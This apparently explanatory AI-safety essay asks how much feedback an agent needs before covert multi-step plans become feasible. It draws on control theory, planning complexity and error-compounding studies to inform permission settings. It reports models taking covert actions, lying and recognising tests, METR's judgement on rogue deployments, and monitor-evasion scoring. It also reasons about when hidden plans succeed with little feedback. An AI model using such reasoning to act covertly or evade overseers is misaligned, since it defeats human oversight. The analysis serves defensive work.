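# How much environmental feedback an AI agent needs before covert multi-step actions become feasible

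## What counts as feedback, and what makes a plan covert?

An AI agent is a software system, built around a trained model, that carries out a task in several steps. It chooses each new action using environmental feedback, which is any information it receives about the world between one action and the next. Agents need this feedback to do useful work, but a question for AI safety is how much of it an agent would need to carry out a long plan without its overseers knowing.

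Developers and users decide how much feedback an agent gets, usually while thinking about convenience or security. OpenAI's documentation describes three common modes for its coding agent, Codex. In the most restricted mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the middle mode, it can edit files and run routine commands inside a workspace. Network access, which OpenAI labels an elevated risk, is off in this mode until the user turns it on. The third mode, whose name begins with "danger", removes the limits on files and network access. Anthropic's Claude Code starts out read-only and asks before it edits files or runs commands. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar limits within the company, where Codex agents can reach the destinations OpenAI expects them to need but require approval for unfamiliar ones.

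Such settings mostly guard against accidents and outside attackers. They also determine what an agent can find out, so anyone choosing between them would want to know how much risk each extra permission adds. Refusing an agent permission to run code would add little safety if it could carry out a hidden plan with no feedback at all, but read-only access would be a strong protection if such plans fail without constant feedback. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a policy study, recommends the old security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Following that advice makes agents less useful, so it helps to know which restrictions reduce the risk.

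### A broken web server, repaired twice

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that "agent" still has no widely accepted definition. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that plans, acts and observes the outcome in a repeating loop.

Suppose a small shop's web server has stopped working, and the owner asks a technician abroad for help. She could send him a letter listing what to do: log in, delete the old log files that have probably filled the disk, restart the web server, and log out. He follows the list, and she never hears how it went. Or she could connect to the server herself and type the commands one at a time. Her first command shows that the disk is half empty, so the log files aren't the problem. She then finds a misspelt line in a settings file, corrects it and restarts the web server.

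Now put a language model in the technician's place. The model is the program that takes in text and produces text. The server, and everything connected to it, is the environment. Each command is an action and each reply an observation. Since a model by itself only produces text, some other software has to pass its commands to the server and carry the replies back, and that software is the scaffold. (Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop a "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the additions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "scaffolding" for the tools and the connecting code together, which is the simpler usage.)

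Engineers would call the letter open-loop control and the typed session closed-loop control. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd divide control into three steps: estimating the state of a system, deciding what to do, and acting. An open-loop controller skips the first step, "like a throttle or a hand brake". They measure the difference using the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's choice of action, which is the number of bits that knowing one tells you about the other. This is zero in open-loop control and above zero in closed-loop control. For example, the letter's instruction to delete the log files is the same whether the disk is full or empty. Feedback can therefore be measured in bits, at least in principle, and Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* uses this measure to bound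 how much feedback can improve on open-loop control.

Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. The technician's letter could tell her nephew to delete the logs if the disk is nearly full and otherwise to check the settings file. She still learns nothing, but he now observes some things for her, and what he does depends on the state of the server. A model that writes a program without running it can do the same, because the program can test conditions when someone else runs it. By Touchette and Lloyd's measure, such a plan is not wholly blind, although its author receives no feedback. The plan can still fail in situations the author did not anticipate.

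Prior knowledge can substitute for missing feedback. A technician who built the server herself will write a far better letter than a stranger, but what she already knew does not count as feedback because it reached her before she acted. By Reid and colleagues' definition, a model that writes one letter is not an agent, because the loop is missing. It still belongs in the comparison as the zero point on the scale.

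### Progress, outcome and detection

Progress feedback is information on whether a single step worked, such as the server's reply that the program is running after the technician types the restart command. Outcome feedback is information on whether the whole plan achieved its goal, which for a shop means that customers can open the page and buy something. Every step can work and the repair still fail, for example if the program is running but a fault elsewhere on the network keeps every customer out. The technician can also learn the outcome without knowing what produced it. If she posts her letter, opens the shop's page from home a week later and finds it working, she can't tell which instruction fixed it, or whether the nephew threw the letter away and called somebody local.

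Detection feedback is information on whether anyone has noticed. It is of little use in an honest repair, so suppose the technician has a harmless secret. Tomorrow is the owner's birthday, and while she is connected she schedules a greeting to appear on the front page at midnight. The server confirms that it has stored the greeting, and at midnight the page displays it. She can't tell from either fact whether the owner looked through his files at nine that evening and found the greeting. Detection feedback can also arrive alone. If she had put the greeting in her letter and the owner had texted her to ask about it, she would have learned that he knew, but not whether the server worked.

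The distinction affects how to read the record of current agents. Reid and colleagues attribute agents' strength in software engineering largely to feedback, since a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. In long-range planning, nothing exists to check the plan against, and early mistakes compound. These examples all concern feedback about progress and outcome. Success at coding is evidence of how agents perform where such feedback is plentiful, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform on plans that depend on whether somebody has noticed.

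### Five levels of access

How much comes back to an agent depends on what it may read, run and reach. Five levels cover most of the range.

| Level | What the agent can do | The technician's equivalent | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write output once and never see it again | Posts a letter | Nothing |
| 2 | Read files without running anything | Receives copies of the settings and log files | How things stand, with no trial of any change |
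| 3 | Run code in a closed sandbox | Works on a copy of the server with no network connection | Progress feedback that holds for the copy |
| 4 | Act on live systems over a network | Logs in to the real server | Progress feedback, and often outcome feedback, from the real system |
| 5 | Keep lasting memory or contact other agents | Keeps a notebook between visits, or phones a colleague | Feedback from earlier sessions and from other positions |

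Codex's read-only mode is at level 2. Its workspace mode with the network off is close to level 3, except that it edits the user's own files rather than copies.

Level 2 fits the definition of feedback a little loosely, but reading does count, because requesting a file is an action and the agent gets the contents back. Reading lets an agent correct a false belief about the server, such as the belief that the disk is full, but it can't show what a change would do. Level 3 can show this, but a copy may differ from the original in the respect that matters.

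The fifth level can be added to any of the others. An agent in a sandbox may keep notes, while an agent on a live network may lose everything when its session ends. Memory lets an agent use slow feedback. An agent that stopped on Tuesday and kept no record can't use a result that arrives on Thursday. Contact with other agents is already common. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent does.

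Detection feedback is missing from the table because no level guarantees it. An agent that can only read might find a file in which the owner mentions the greeting, while an agent with full access to the live server might learn nothing about what the owner knows.

Action and observation are separate channels, and a developer can in principle open one without the other. *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, from permissions, its authorisations to use them. A system may be able to read social media posts but lack permission to publish any. The letter is the reverse case, where the system can act but not observe. In practice, most permissions widen both channels. Permission to run code lets an agent change things and see what the change did. It can also weaken oversight, since the *Playbook* notes that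 a system free to run arbitrary code can do so without the overseer's knowledge. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* adds that limits on files and limits on the network have to come together, because a gap in either can defeat the other.

Results from one level do not fully carry over to the next. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes that a bare model's answers to questions show how the same model will behave inside a scaffold, where its inputs, outputs and interactions all differ. For example, a model's description of how it would repair a server gives little evidence of what it would do with access to that server.

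### Covert plans, and when one is feasible

An action is covert if the agent hides the action or its purpose from its overseers. Even an action they see can therefore be covert, as when an owner watches a repair technician store a file and wrongly assumes it is part of the repair. A covert multi-step plan is a series of actions, with later ones depending on earlier ones, towards a goal that the overseers do not know about.

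Experiments so far have mostly looked at short covert plans. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on work with OpenAI, describes scenarios of perhaps five to ten steps in which a model might take hidden actions, strategically omit important information, or lie. The researchers used these as a stand-in for the long, coherent schemes that worry them more, which models at the time did not pursue.

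A covert plan is feasible to the extent that every step is likely to work and nobody is likely to notice in time. As a formula:

chance of success = P(every step works) × P(nobody notices in time, given that every step works)

If the technician has a 90% chance of getting the greeting in place, and then a 70% chance that the owner doesn't find it before midnight, the surprise has a 63% chance of working. The owner is meant to notice the greeting after midnight, so discovery then doesn't count as failure. For a harmful plan, the equivalent deadline is when the overseers can no longer stop or undo what the agent has done. Discovery a month after irreversible damage therefore doesn't make a plan infeasible, but discovery within the hour does if the overseers then fully reverse the agent's actions.

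Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, score their simulations by nearly the same rule. They ran 13 models through 400 test cases and counted a case as a failure only when the model both completed the harmful objective and escaped detection by a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. The monitor reads the record only after the run has finished, so it can't interrupt the model or give it feedback while it is acting. The measure therefore doesn't consider whether detection came in time, and the failure rates describe what models manage without feedback from the monitor about detection.

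Feasibility is a matter of degree, and no agreed threshold exists. A plan with a one-in-twenty chance of success is unlikely to work on a single attempt. That is less reassuring if the plan can be tried over thousands of sessions, although each attempt that someone notices also makes overseers more watchful.

### Ability and inclination

How much an agent must observe to carry out a covert plan is a question about its ability, not about whether it would try. *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, and its propensities as what it tends to do in actual use. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction and add the deployment environment as a third factor. Capability in the *Playbook*'s sense is an upper limit, and we need to find out how far below it an agent performs as it gets less feedback.

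The covert-action experiments show why inclination and skill need separate treatment. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. That is a large change in inclination, but teaching the model to refuse and to escalate to a human gives no reason to think it lost the underlying skill. Even the change in inclination is hard to interpret, because models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was under evaluation in 54% of cases on the strictest count. Recognising tests is one form of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people observe it.

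METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and concluded that these agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, but METR expected that limit to loosen substantially within months. This judgement combines ability and inclination and is based on the access the agents already had, so it does not establish how much of that access they needed.

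Work on AI motives states the worry about hidden plans most fully. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether advanced AIs might perform well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. In his account, scheming requires situational awareness, goals that reach beyond the training episode, and a strategy of scoring well now to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed and situationally aware model trained by the standard methods of the day, which he describes as a gut estimate.

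Carlsmith's argument involves observation only indirectly. A scheming model would have to look for chances to escape or defect, and he suggests that developers could make real chances harder to tell from traps. The model would need information to tell them apart. He also treats a model's inclination to scheme as partly dependent on its ability, since scheming is worthwhile only if the later bid for power is likely enough to succeed. A model has less reason to wait for an opportunity if its plan cannot work without feedback.

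The question about feedback is older than the one about covertness and doesn't involve motives. Touchette and Lloyd studied what a controller can achieve with and without observing the physical system it controls. Their examples included systems as simple as a single bit, as well as chaotic ones.

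## What does theory say about acting without seeing?

Suppose the technician can't log in to the shop's server and can only press its power button by remote control. The button turns the machine on if it is off, and off if it is on. She wants it on. If she has no idea which state it is in, her chance of success is 50% whether or not she presses the button. If she can see the power light, that single yes-or-no answer lets her succeed every time. This is the simplest example in Touchette and Lloyd's work, where a controller can either keep a bit as it is or flip it.

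Entropy measures how uncertain she is. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions, on average, that an efficient questioner needs to find out which state the machine is in:

H(X) = sum over all states of p × log2(1/p)

Here X is the state before she acts, and p is the probability of each possible state. A machine that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy. One that is on 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and one that is certainly on has none. The mutual information between the state and her action A is I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A), where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once her action is known. If the machine is equally likely to be on or off and she presses the button only when the light is off, her action reveals the earlier state, so the mutual information is one bit.

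### One bit of order for one bit of observation

Touchette and Lloyd's main theorem limits what a controller can gain by looking:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

ΔH is the entropy that the controller removes, meaning the uncertainty about the system before the action minus the uncertainty after it. ΔH_blind is the most that any blind, or open-loop, controller could remove. Each bit of entropy removed beyond ΔH_blind therefore requires at least one bit of observation. With the toggle, ΔH_blind is zero, because flipping an unknown state leaves it just as unknown. Seeing the light gives the technician one bit of information, which allows them to remove one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

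Touchette and Lloyd also analyze a faulty sensor. If the light shows the wrong state 10% of the time, it provides only 0.53 bits of information, so the technician can remove only that much uncertainty. If she knows the light is always wrong, it is as useful as one that is always right, because she can reverse each reading.

She would need no light if the server had a switch with an "on" position, because moving the switch to "on" gives the same result from either starting state. The toggle requires information only because it swaps the two states instead of turning both into one. Many computer commands work like the switch. For example, a command that replaces a settings file with a fixed text leaves the same file whatever was there before. Much of what a letter of instructions can achieve comes from such commands, and an agent that can't see its results would do well to prefer them.

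The proof treats a controller that can see as a collection of blind controllers, one for each action. On all the occasions when the technician presses the button, she performs the same action, whatever she saw beforehand, and a blind controller could perform it too. So she can remove at most ΔH_blind from the uncertainty that remained when she chose to press. The same holds for every other action. Averaged over all her actions, the final entropy is therefore at least H(X|A) − ΔH_blind. The starting entropy was H(X), so she removes at most H(X) − H(X|A) + ΔH_blind, where the first two terms are the mutual information between X and A.

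### A guessing game

A slightly larger example shows how the value of observation can build up. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and then a player enters a five-bit string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the secret string. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing can't do better than entering the same string every time, such as 11111. Across the 32 cases, the output is then 00000 twice, 11111 never, and each of the other 30 strings once. Its entropy is 2/32 × 4 + 30/32 × 5, or 4.94 bits, only slightly less than the initial 5 bits. A player who can see the first bit copies it and enters ones for the rest, which doubles her chance of a match, and each further bit she sees doubles it again.

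| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | Certain | 0 |

The fifth bit removes more uncertainty than the first four together. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total uncertainty removed, not the gain from each extra bit. So seeing only some of the bits can help very little. A player who has seen two of the five still fails seven times out of eight.

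The theorem's bound is often loose because ΔH_blind is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, including ones that never occur in the game. If the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, each half the time, a blind player who entered 11111 would get 00000 every time and remove one bit. ΔH_blind is therefore 1, although a blind player in the real game removes only 0.06 bits. An observer who knows only that a player reduced the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83 can use the theorem to conclude that she saw at least 1.17 bits of the secret, though she actually saw four.

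The generous maximum is still necessary, because once a player has seen something, the remaining possibilities form a new starting distribution. A fixed action may do far better on that distribution than on the original. Suppose a wrong guess made the computer output a random string. From many starting points, a blind guess would then increase the entropy, while a player who saw everything could still remove all of it. Her gain over the blind result from the same starting point would exceed the number of bits she had seen.

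Entropy also measures predictability, not success. A command that wiped the server's disk would leave it in a very predictable state, but the shop would still be closed. Touchette and Lloyd accept this and describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control. The same tools can be applied to an actual goal. If the server has one of two equally likely faults, each needing a different repair, then choosing the right repair 75% of the time takes at least 0.19 bits of information about the fault, and choosing it 99% of the time takes at least 0.92 bits.

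### A password worth a million bits

Researchers who study the mathematics of agents have found that one more bit of observation can give an agent more than one more bit of optimization, contrary to the natural conjecture. Optimization here means steering the world towards an outcome that the agent has chosen.

In the counterexample, an agent wants to send a million-bit message through a gate that lets the message pass only if the agent also supplies a random 50-bit password. If the agent has to guess the password, it will be right about once in 10^15 attempts, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit of the output. If it has seen the password, it controls all million bits, so observing 50 bits increases its control by almost a million bits.

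This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which concerns how predictable the outcome becomes, while the password example concerns how many outcomes the agent can choose between. When the agent has to guess, the outcome is very predictable because the gate almost certainly stays shut, but the agent has almost no choice about it.

The theorem also holds if we restate the example in terms of entropy. Suppose the gate guards a disk holding a million bits of random data, which anyone with the password can overwrite. ΔH_blind is the best case over all starting distributions, including one where the password is always the same known string. A blind controller could wipe the disk in that case, so ΔH_blind is already about a million bits, and everything the password holder does stays within the limit. The theorem therefore puts hardly any limit on what a few observed bits can do in a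 system that contains a lock.

Some people find this leverage artificial because the password holder contributes very little, and somebody else built the system that the password unlocks. A thief with someone's bank details can move a fortune only because the bank already has systems that move money on request. Most of the physical world doesn't work like this. If it did, a short formula could produce enormous effects anywhere. The leverage therefore exists only where such a system already exists.

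That seems right, but it is not very reassuring about agents that work on computers. Computer systems are full of locks, because their designers want a short password, access token or address to let the right person do a great deal. An agent in such a system may need only a little feedback, if it is the right feedback.

### General facts and local facts

One possible objection to the claim about locks is that knowing how to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air takes few bits to write down and helps feed much of the world, even though no one built a lock there. But that is general knowledge about how the world works, whereas the password is a fact about one particular thing.

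A general fact holds in many places, so a model can learn it in training. Examples are how web servers behave, what a given command does, and where a settings file usually is. A local fact, such as a password, the free space on a disk, or today's configuration, holds in one place and often for a limited time. A model that hasn't been told a local fact must observe it or guess.

Touchette and Lloyd's definitions contain nearly the same division. Their blind controller may have information about how likely each starting state is and what each action does in each state, but not about which state the system is actually in. General facts therefore don't count towards I(X;A) in their theorem. Local facts do, even if the agent had them before its first step, as when its instructions include a full description of the network. Restricting an agent's feedback achieves less if its instructions already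 contain what it would have needed to find out.

General knowledge can also make a local fact easier to guess. If nine servers in ten keep the settings file in the standard place, an agent that can't see the server will guess the location correctly nine times in ten, though the chance of at least one wrong guess grows over many steps. General knowledge about passwords, however, doesn't help an agent guess a random 50-bit password. Most local facts lie somewhere between these two cases. For example, a model may have seen a public copy of a configuration file in training, but the owner may have changed the file since. People disagree about how much a far more capable system could infer about a local situation from a few clues.

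### Feedback at the right time

The results so far concern a single action. In a longer plan it also matters when the feedback arrives, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate for the case that control engineers understand best. Think of a broom balanced on a hand. If nobody corrects it, a small tilt becomes a larger one. In a linear system, the error grows by a constant factor λ at each step. If λ is above 1 the system is unstable, and if it is below 1 errors die away on their own. A system may have several such modes, each with its own λ. A controller can keep the system stable only if it receives more than this many bits per step:

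sum of log2|λ| over the unstable modes

When λ is 2, the range of possible states doubles at each step. A yes-or-no answer halves that range, so one bit per step is just enough to keep it from growing. When λ is 1.1, the system needs about 0.14 bits per step, or one yes-or-no answer every seven steps. A system with both of these unstable modes needs more than 1.14 bits per step, and adding a stable mode doesn't change the total. Without feedback, an error grows 117-fold in 50 steps when λ is 1.1, and more than a hundredfold in seven steps when λ is 2.

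In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) compare the data rate theorem to Shannon's source coding theorem. Shannon showed that the entropy of a source sets the minimum number of bits needed to transmit its messages. Similarly, the rate at which a system generates uncertainty sets the minimum feedback needed to control it.

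The figure of 0.14 bits is an average, and a controller can approach it only if the size of its messages may vary. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, found the minimum for a controller that receives one message of fixed size at every step. The number of different possible messages it needs is λ rounded down to a whole number, plus one. If λ is at least 1 but less than 2, it needs two possible messages, so one bit per step is enough. If λ is exactly 2, it needs three.

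The method uses the one bit in two ways. Usually the bit indicates which side of the target the system is on, and the controller pushes the system back by an amount worked out in advance. Every so often the bit instead indicates whether the system is still within the range the controller has estimated for it. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and tests larger and larger ranges until it finds the system again. A controller with very little feedback therefore has to use some of it to check its own estimates, and it needs memory to interpret each bit. Control is also less precise near the limit. If no single disturbance exceeds a given size, one bit per step can keep the error within about 2.2 times that size when λ is 1.1, but only within 20 times when λ is 1.9.

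A high average rate isn't enough if the feedback arrives irregularly. Minero and colleagues studied links whose capacity changes at random, including some that occasionally lose a message. Even if every message that arrives gives the exact state of the system, the average squared error stays bounded only if the fraction of messages lost is below 1/λ². This limit is 83% when λ is 1.1 and 25% when λ is 2. During a long enough gap, the error grows so large that later messages, however detailed, can't make up for it on average.

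Most real systems are nonlinear. Touchette and Lloyd studied a chaotic system in which every available action spreads nearby states further apart. A blind controller cannot steer it, and a controller that can see needs at least as many bits per step as the slowest available rate of spreading. But no single formula covers all nonlinear systems. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), keeping such a system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. In linear systems, all three lead to the same theorem.

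The standard theorem also assumes that λ is known. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) treats the case where the system is known only roughly. If errors could either grow by 10% a step or double, the controller has to allow for doubling until it can rule that out.

An agent can follow a plan without feedback for a long time if small mistakes fade, as when a later command overwrites an earlier error. If mistakes grow, the agent needs some regular feedback, and the faster they grow, the more it needs.

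### Plans that work whatever happens

The technician's letter is what computer scientists call a conformant plan, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, whatever the outcomes of any uncertain actions. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) traces the problem of finding such plans to Goldman and Boddy in 1996. Suppose the fault is either a full disk or a damaged settings file. A letter that tells the owner to delete the old logs, replace the settings file with a good copy and restart the server works in either case. If the remedy for one fault made the other worse, there might be no conformant plan, and the technician would need to inspect the server first.

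Planning theorists have worked out how hard it is for a computer to decide whether there is a plan that is certain to succeed. Rintanen (2004) collected the known results in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* and added the last row of the table.

| What the agent faces | Class for which the problem is complete | Resource that defines the class |
|---|---|---|
| A known start and predictable actions | PSPACE | Polynomial memory |
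| Uncertainty, with everything visible | EXP | Exponential time |
| Uncertainty, with nothing visible | EXPSPACE | Exponential memory |
| Uncertainty, with some things visible | 2-EXP | Doubly exponential time |

"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Planning blind is hard because the planner must keep track of every state the world might be in. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and the number of different sets of those states has 309 digits. Planning with partial sight is harder still, because the planner must track these sets and also prepare a response to everything it might see. An agent with partial sight has far more plans to search through, but it isn't at a disadvantage, because it can still follow any blind plan by ignoring what it sees.

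These results concern plans that can't fail. If a plan only has to succeed with some lower probability, such as 90%, the blind version of the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Rintanen explains that a longer plan may always raise the chance of success, so a search has no point at which it can safely stop. The feasibility of a covert plan is also a matter of probability, so the same limit applies to determining whether a blind one exists with a given chance of working.

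Bonet (2006), in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, considered agents that can look only a few times. His example is Mastermind, in which a player works out a secret colour code from the answers to her guesses. She normally uses earlier answers to choose each guess, but with three positions and three colours, three guesses written down in advance are enough to identify any of the 27 codes. She still needs the answers, because they are her only source of the 4.75 bits that specify the code, but they can all arrive at the end. Such delayed feedback works well for finding something out, but it can't help an agent correct an action halfway through.

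Bonet also showed that letting an agent change course a limited number of times doesn't make planning easier in the worst case. Even if such an agent can see everything, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, just as it is for an agent that can never change course. The difficulty falls to EXP only when there is no limit.

Worst-case results can exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary problems. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that restricting the search to plans of moderate size moves one version of the problem from EXPSPACE to a far lower complexity class, where good rules of thumb are conceivable. Most repairs to a web server need only a short plan. A language model also proposes a plan that resembles ones that have worked before, rather than searching through all possible plans, and its proposal may be good enough without being certain to succeed.

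### What the theorems leave out

All of these results assume that the agent has excellent general knowledge. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem compares a controller with the best possible blind one, the data-rate theorem takes λ as known, and a planning problem comes with a complete list of actions and their effects. A language model's knowledge of how systems behave is wide but patchy. It may be wrong about what a command does, and it will then need feedback to discover the mistake. The theorems therefore give the minimum feedback needed, and an actual model may need much more.

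An agent can also have information and fail to use it. A player in the guessing game who saw all five bits and entered the opposite of each would have the maximum mutual information with the secret but never match it. Similarly, a model may receive an error message that explains exactly what went wrong and carry on as before.

Putting numbers into the formulas is also difficult. Nobody knows the probability of every possible state of a company's network, so nobody can calculate its entropy or work out what the best blind agent would achieve there. Counting the data that a scaffold returns doesn't solve the problem, because a 10,000-word log file might contain only one relevant bit, while a short reply might contain a password.

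For covert plans, the most important omission from these models is overseers. Observing the system carries no penalty and alerts no one. The disturbances may be large, but they don't come from people who become suspicious and respond. If we added overseers to the models, whether they had noticed anything would be one more local fact. An agent might know from general knowledge how often overseers notice such things, but it couldn't infer from that whether these overseers had noticed this time, and they may have good reason to hide it from the agent.

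## How fast do unseen errors add up over a long task?

Suppose the technician's letter contains 50 instructions, each with a 95% chance of working, and the repair needs all of them to work. The repair's chance of success is 0.95 to the 50th power, or 7.7%. If she types the commands herself, she can see whether each one failed and retry it once. Both attempts at a step fail only one time in 400, so the chance that all 50 steps work rises to 88%. She types two or three extra commands on average.

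To do as well by letter, she would have to write instructions that fail one time in 400 instead of one in 20. For this task, one retry after each failure helps as much as cutting her error rate twentyfold.

She could also check the server less often, only after every few steps. If she finds that anything has gone wrong, she would repeat the steps since the previous check, at most once.

| Steps between checks | Chance that the repair succeeds |
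|---|---|
| Never checks | 7.7% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 25 | 23% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 1 | 88% |

A single check at the end (outcome feedback) only doubles her chance, because a second run through the whole list is as likely to fail as the first. She would have to be willing to go through the list up to 27 times to reach 88% this way. But five evenly spaced checks raise her chance from 7.7% to 42%, so a plan can gain a lot from occasional feedback.

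### Failures she can't see, undo or retry

The 88% figure depends on her seeing every failure and being able to undo it, and on steps and retries failing independently of each other. These conditions often don't hold in real tasks.

A command can report success after changing the wrong file. If the server reports every failure, an agent has an 88% chance of getting all 50 steps right. That chance drops to 70% if the server reports nine in ten failures, and to 26% if it reports only half.

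Irreversible failures lower the chance of success as much as unseen ones. If she sees every failure, but one in ten of them destroys something she can't restore, her chance is again 70%. She may know to stop when she sees such a failure, but she can no longer complete the repair.

Retries may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If she has the wrong password, repeating the command will fail again. If a retry works only half the time, the chance of completing the repair is 28%. An error message that explains the cause is therefore more useful than one that only reports a failure, because she can change the command before she tries again.

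But dependence between steps can help a blind plan. Suppose all 50 instructions rest on one belief about the server, which has a 95% chance of being true, and nothing else can go wrong. Each instruction still works 95% of the time, but they all work or fail together, so the letter also succeeds 95% of the time. How well a long plan does without feedback therefore depends on the number of separate facts it relies on as well as the accuracy of each step. An agent that can't get feedback would do well to choose a plan that relies on few.

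### Mistakes that lead somewhere unfamiliar

A mistake can also make the next mistake more likely. Researchers have studied this closely in imitation learning, where a program is trained to copy an expert. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. The driver almost never drifts to the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If the program drifts there, it hasn't learned what to do and will probably make another mistake.

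Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step on the familiar path, and T the number of steps. If the program never recovers, a mistake at the first step can spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) ≈ εT²/2

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010. For a task of T steps with an error rate of ε per step, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT², up to a constant factor, since the program can't get more than T steps wrong. A program that recovers immediately gets only about εT steps wrong. With a 1% error rate, it gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong over 50 steps and 1 over 100. A program that never recovers gets an average of 11 wrong over 50 steps and 37 over 100.

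The remedy is to let the program act during training and have the expert demonstrate what to do in the situations it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes methods that do this and keep the expected number of mistakes roughly proportional to εT. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, even a program that can question the expert does no better than one that only copies. In some environments the program can't recover from a mistake, so the expert has nothing to teach it.

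The program that never recovers observes just as much as the one that does, so it is hard in practice to separate an agent's need for feedback from its skill in using it. More feedback may do little for an agent that can't recover, while a skilled agent may perform much worse with less.

### Thousands of additions without a check

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have a similar problem. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the plan. It received no feedback on whether its total was right.

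Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant 95% accuracy per step would do about as badly, but these models' accuracy fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When the history contained errors, the models made more errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. They found the same effect in more realistic tests, including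 one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

This suggests that seeing more does not always help. The models could see what they had done but not which answers were wrong, and the record made them perform worse. Deleting the earlier history reduced the problem. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their previous answers were all correct or all wrong. One possible reason is that training by trial and error favored correct results over likely continuations. Another is that the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

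The researchers then gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed on lists longer than about six words. The reasoning models of 2025 handled much longer lists. The last column shows the error rate per step that would produce each result if every step were equally reliable.

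| Model | Steps completed in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Small gains in accuracy make such large differences because the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. A model has an even chance of completing about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show the improvement from 99% to 99.9% as less than one percentage point.

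GPT-5's 2,176-step run is the closest example in this section to a blind plan, since the model received no information between the first step and the last. At its implied error rate, it would complete 50 steps 99.5% of the time. But the prompt contained every fact it needed, and addition is entirely predictable. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. The result suggests that if a strong model's 50-step blind plan failed, the cause would seldom be a slip in carrying it out, and would more likely be something the model didn't know about the server.

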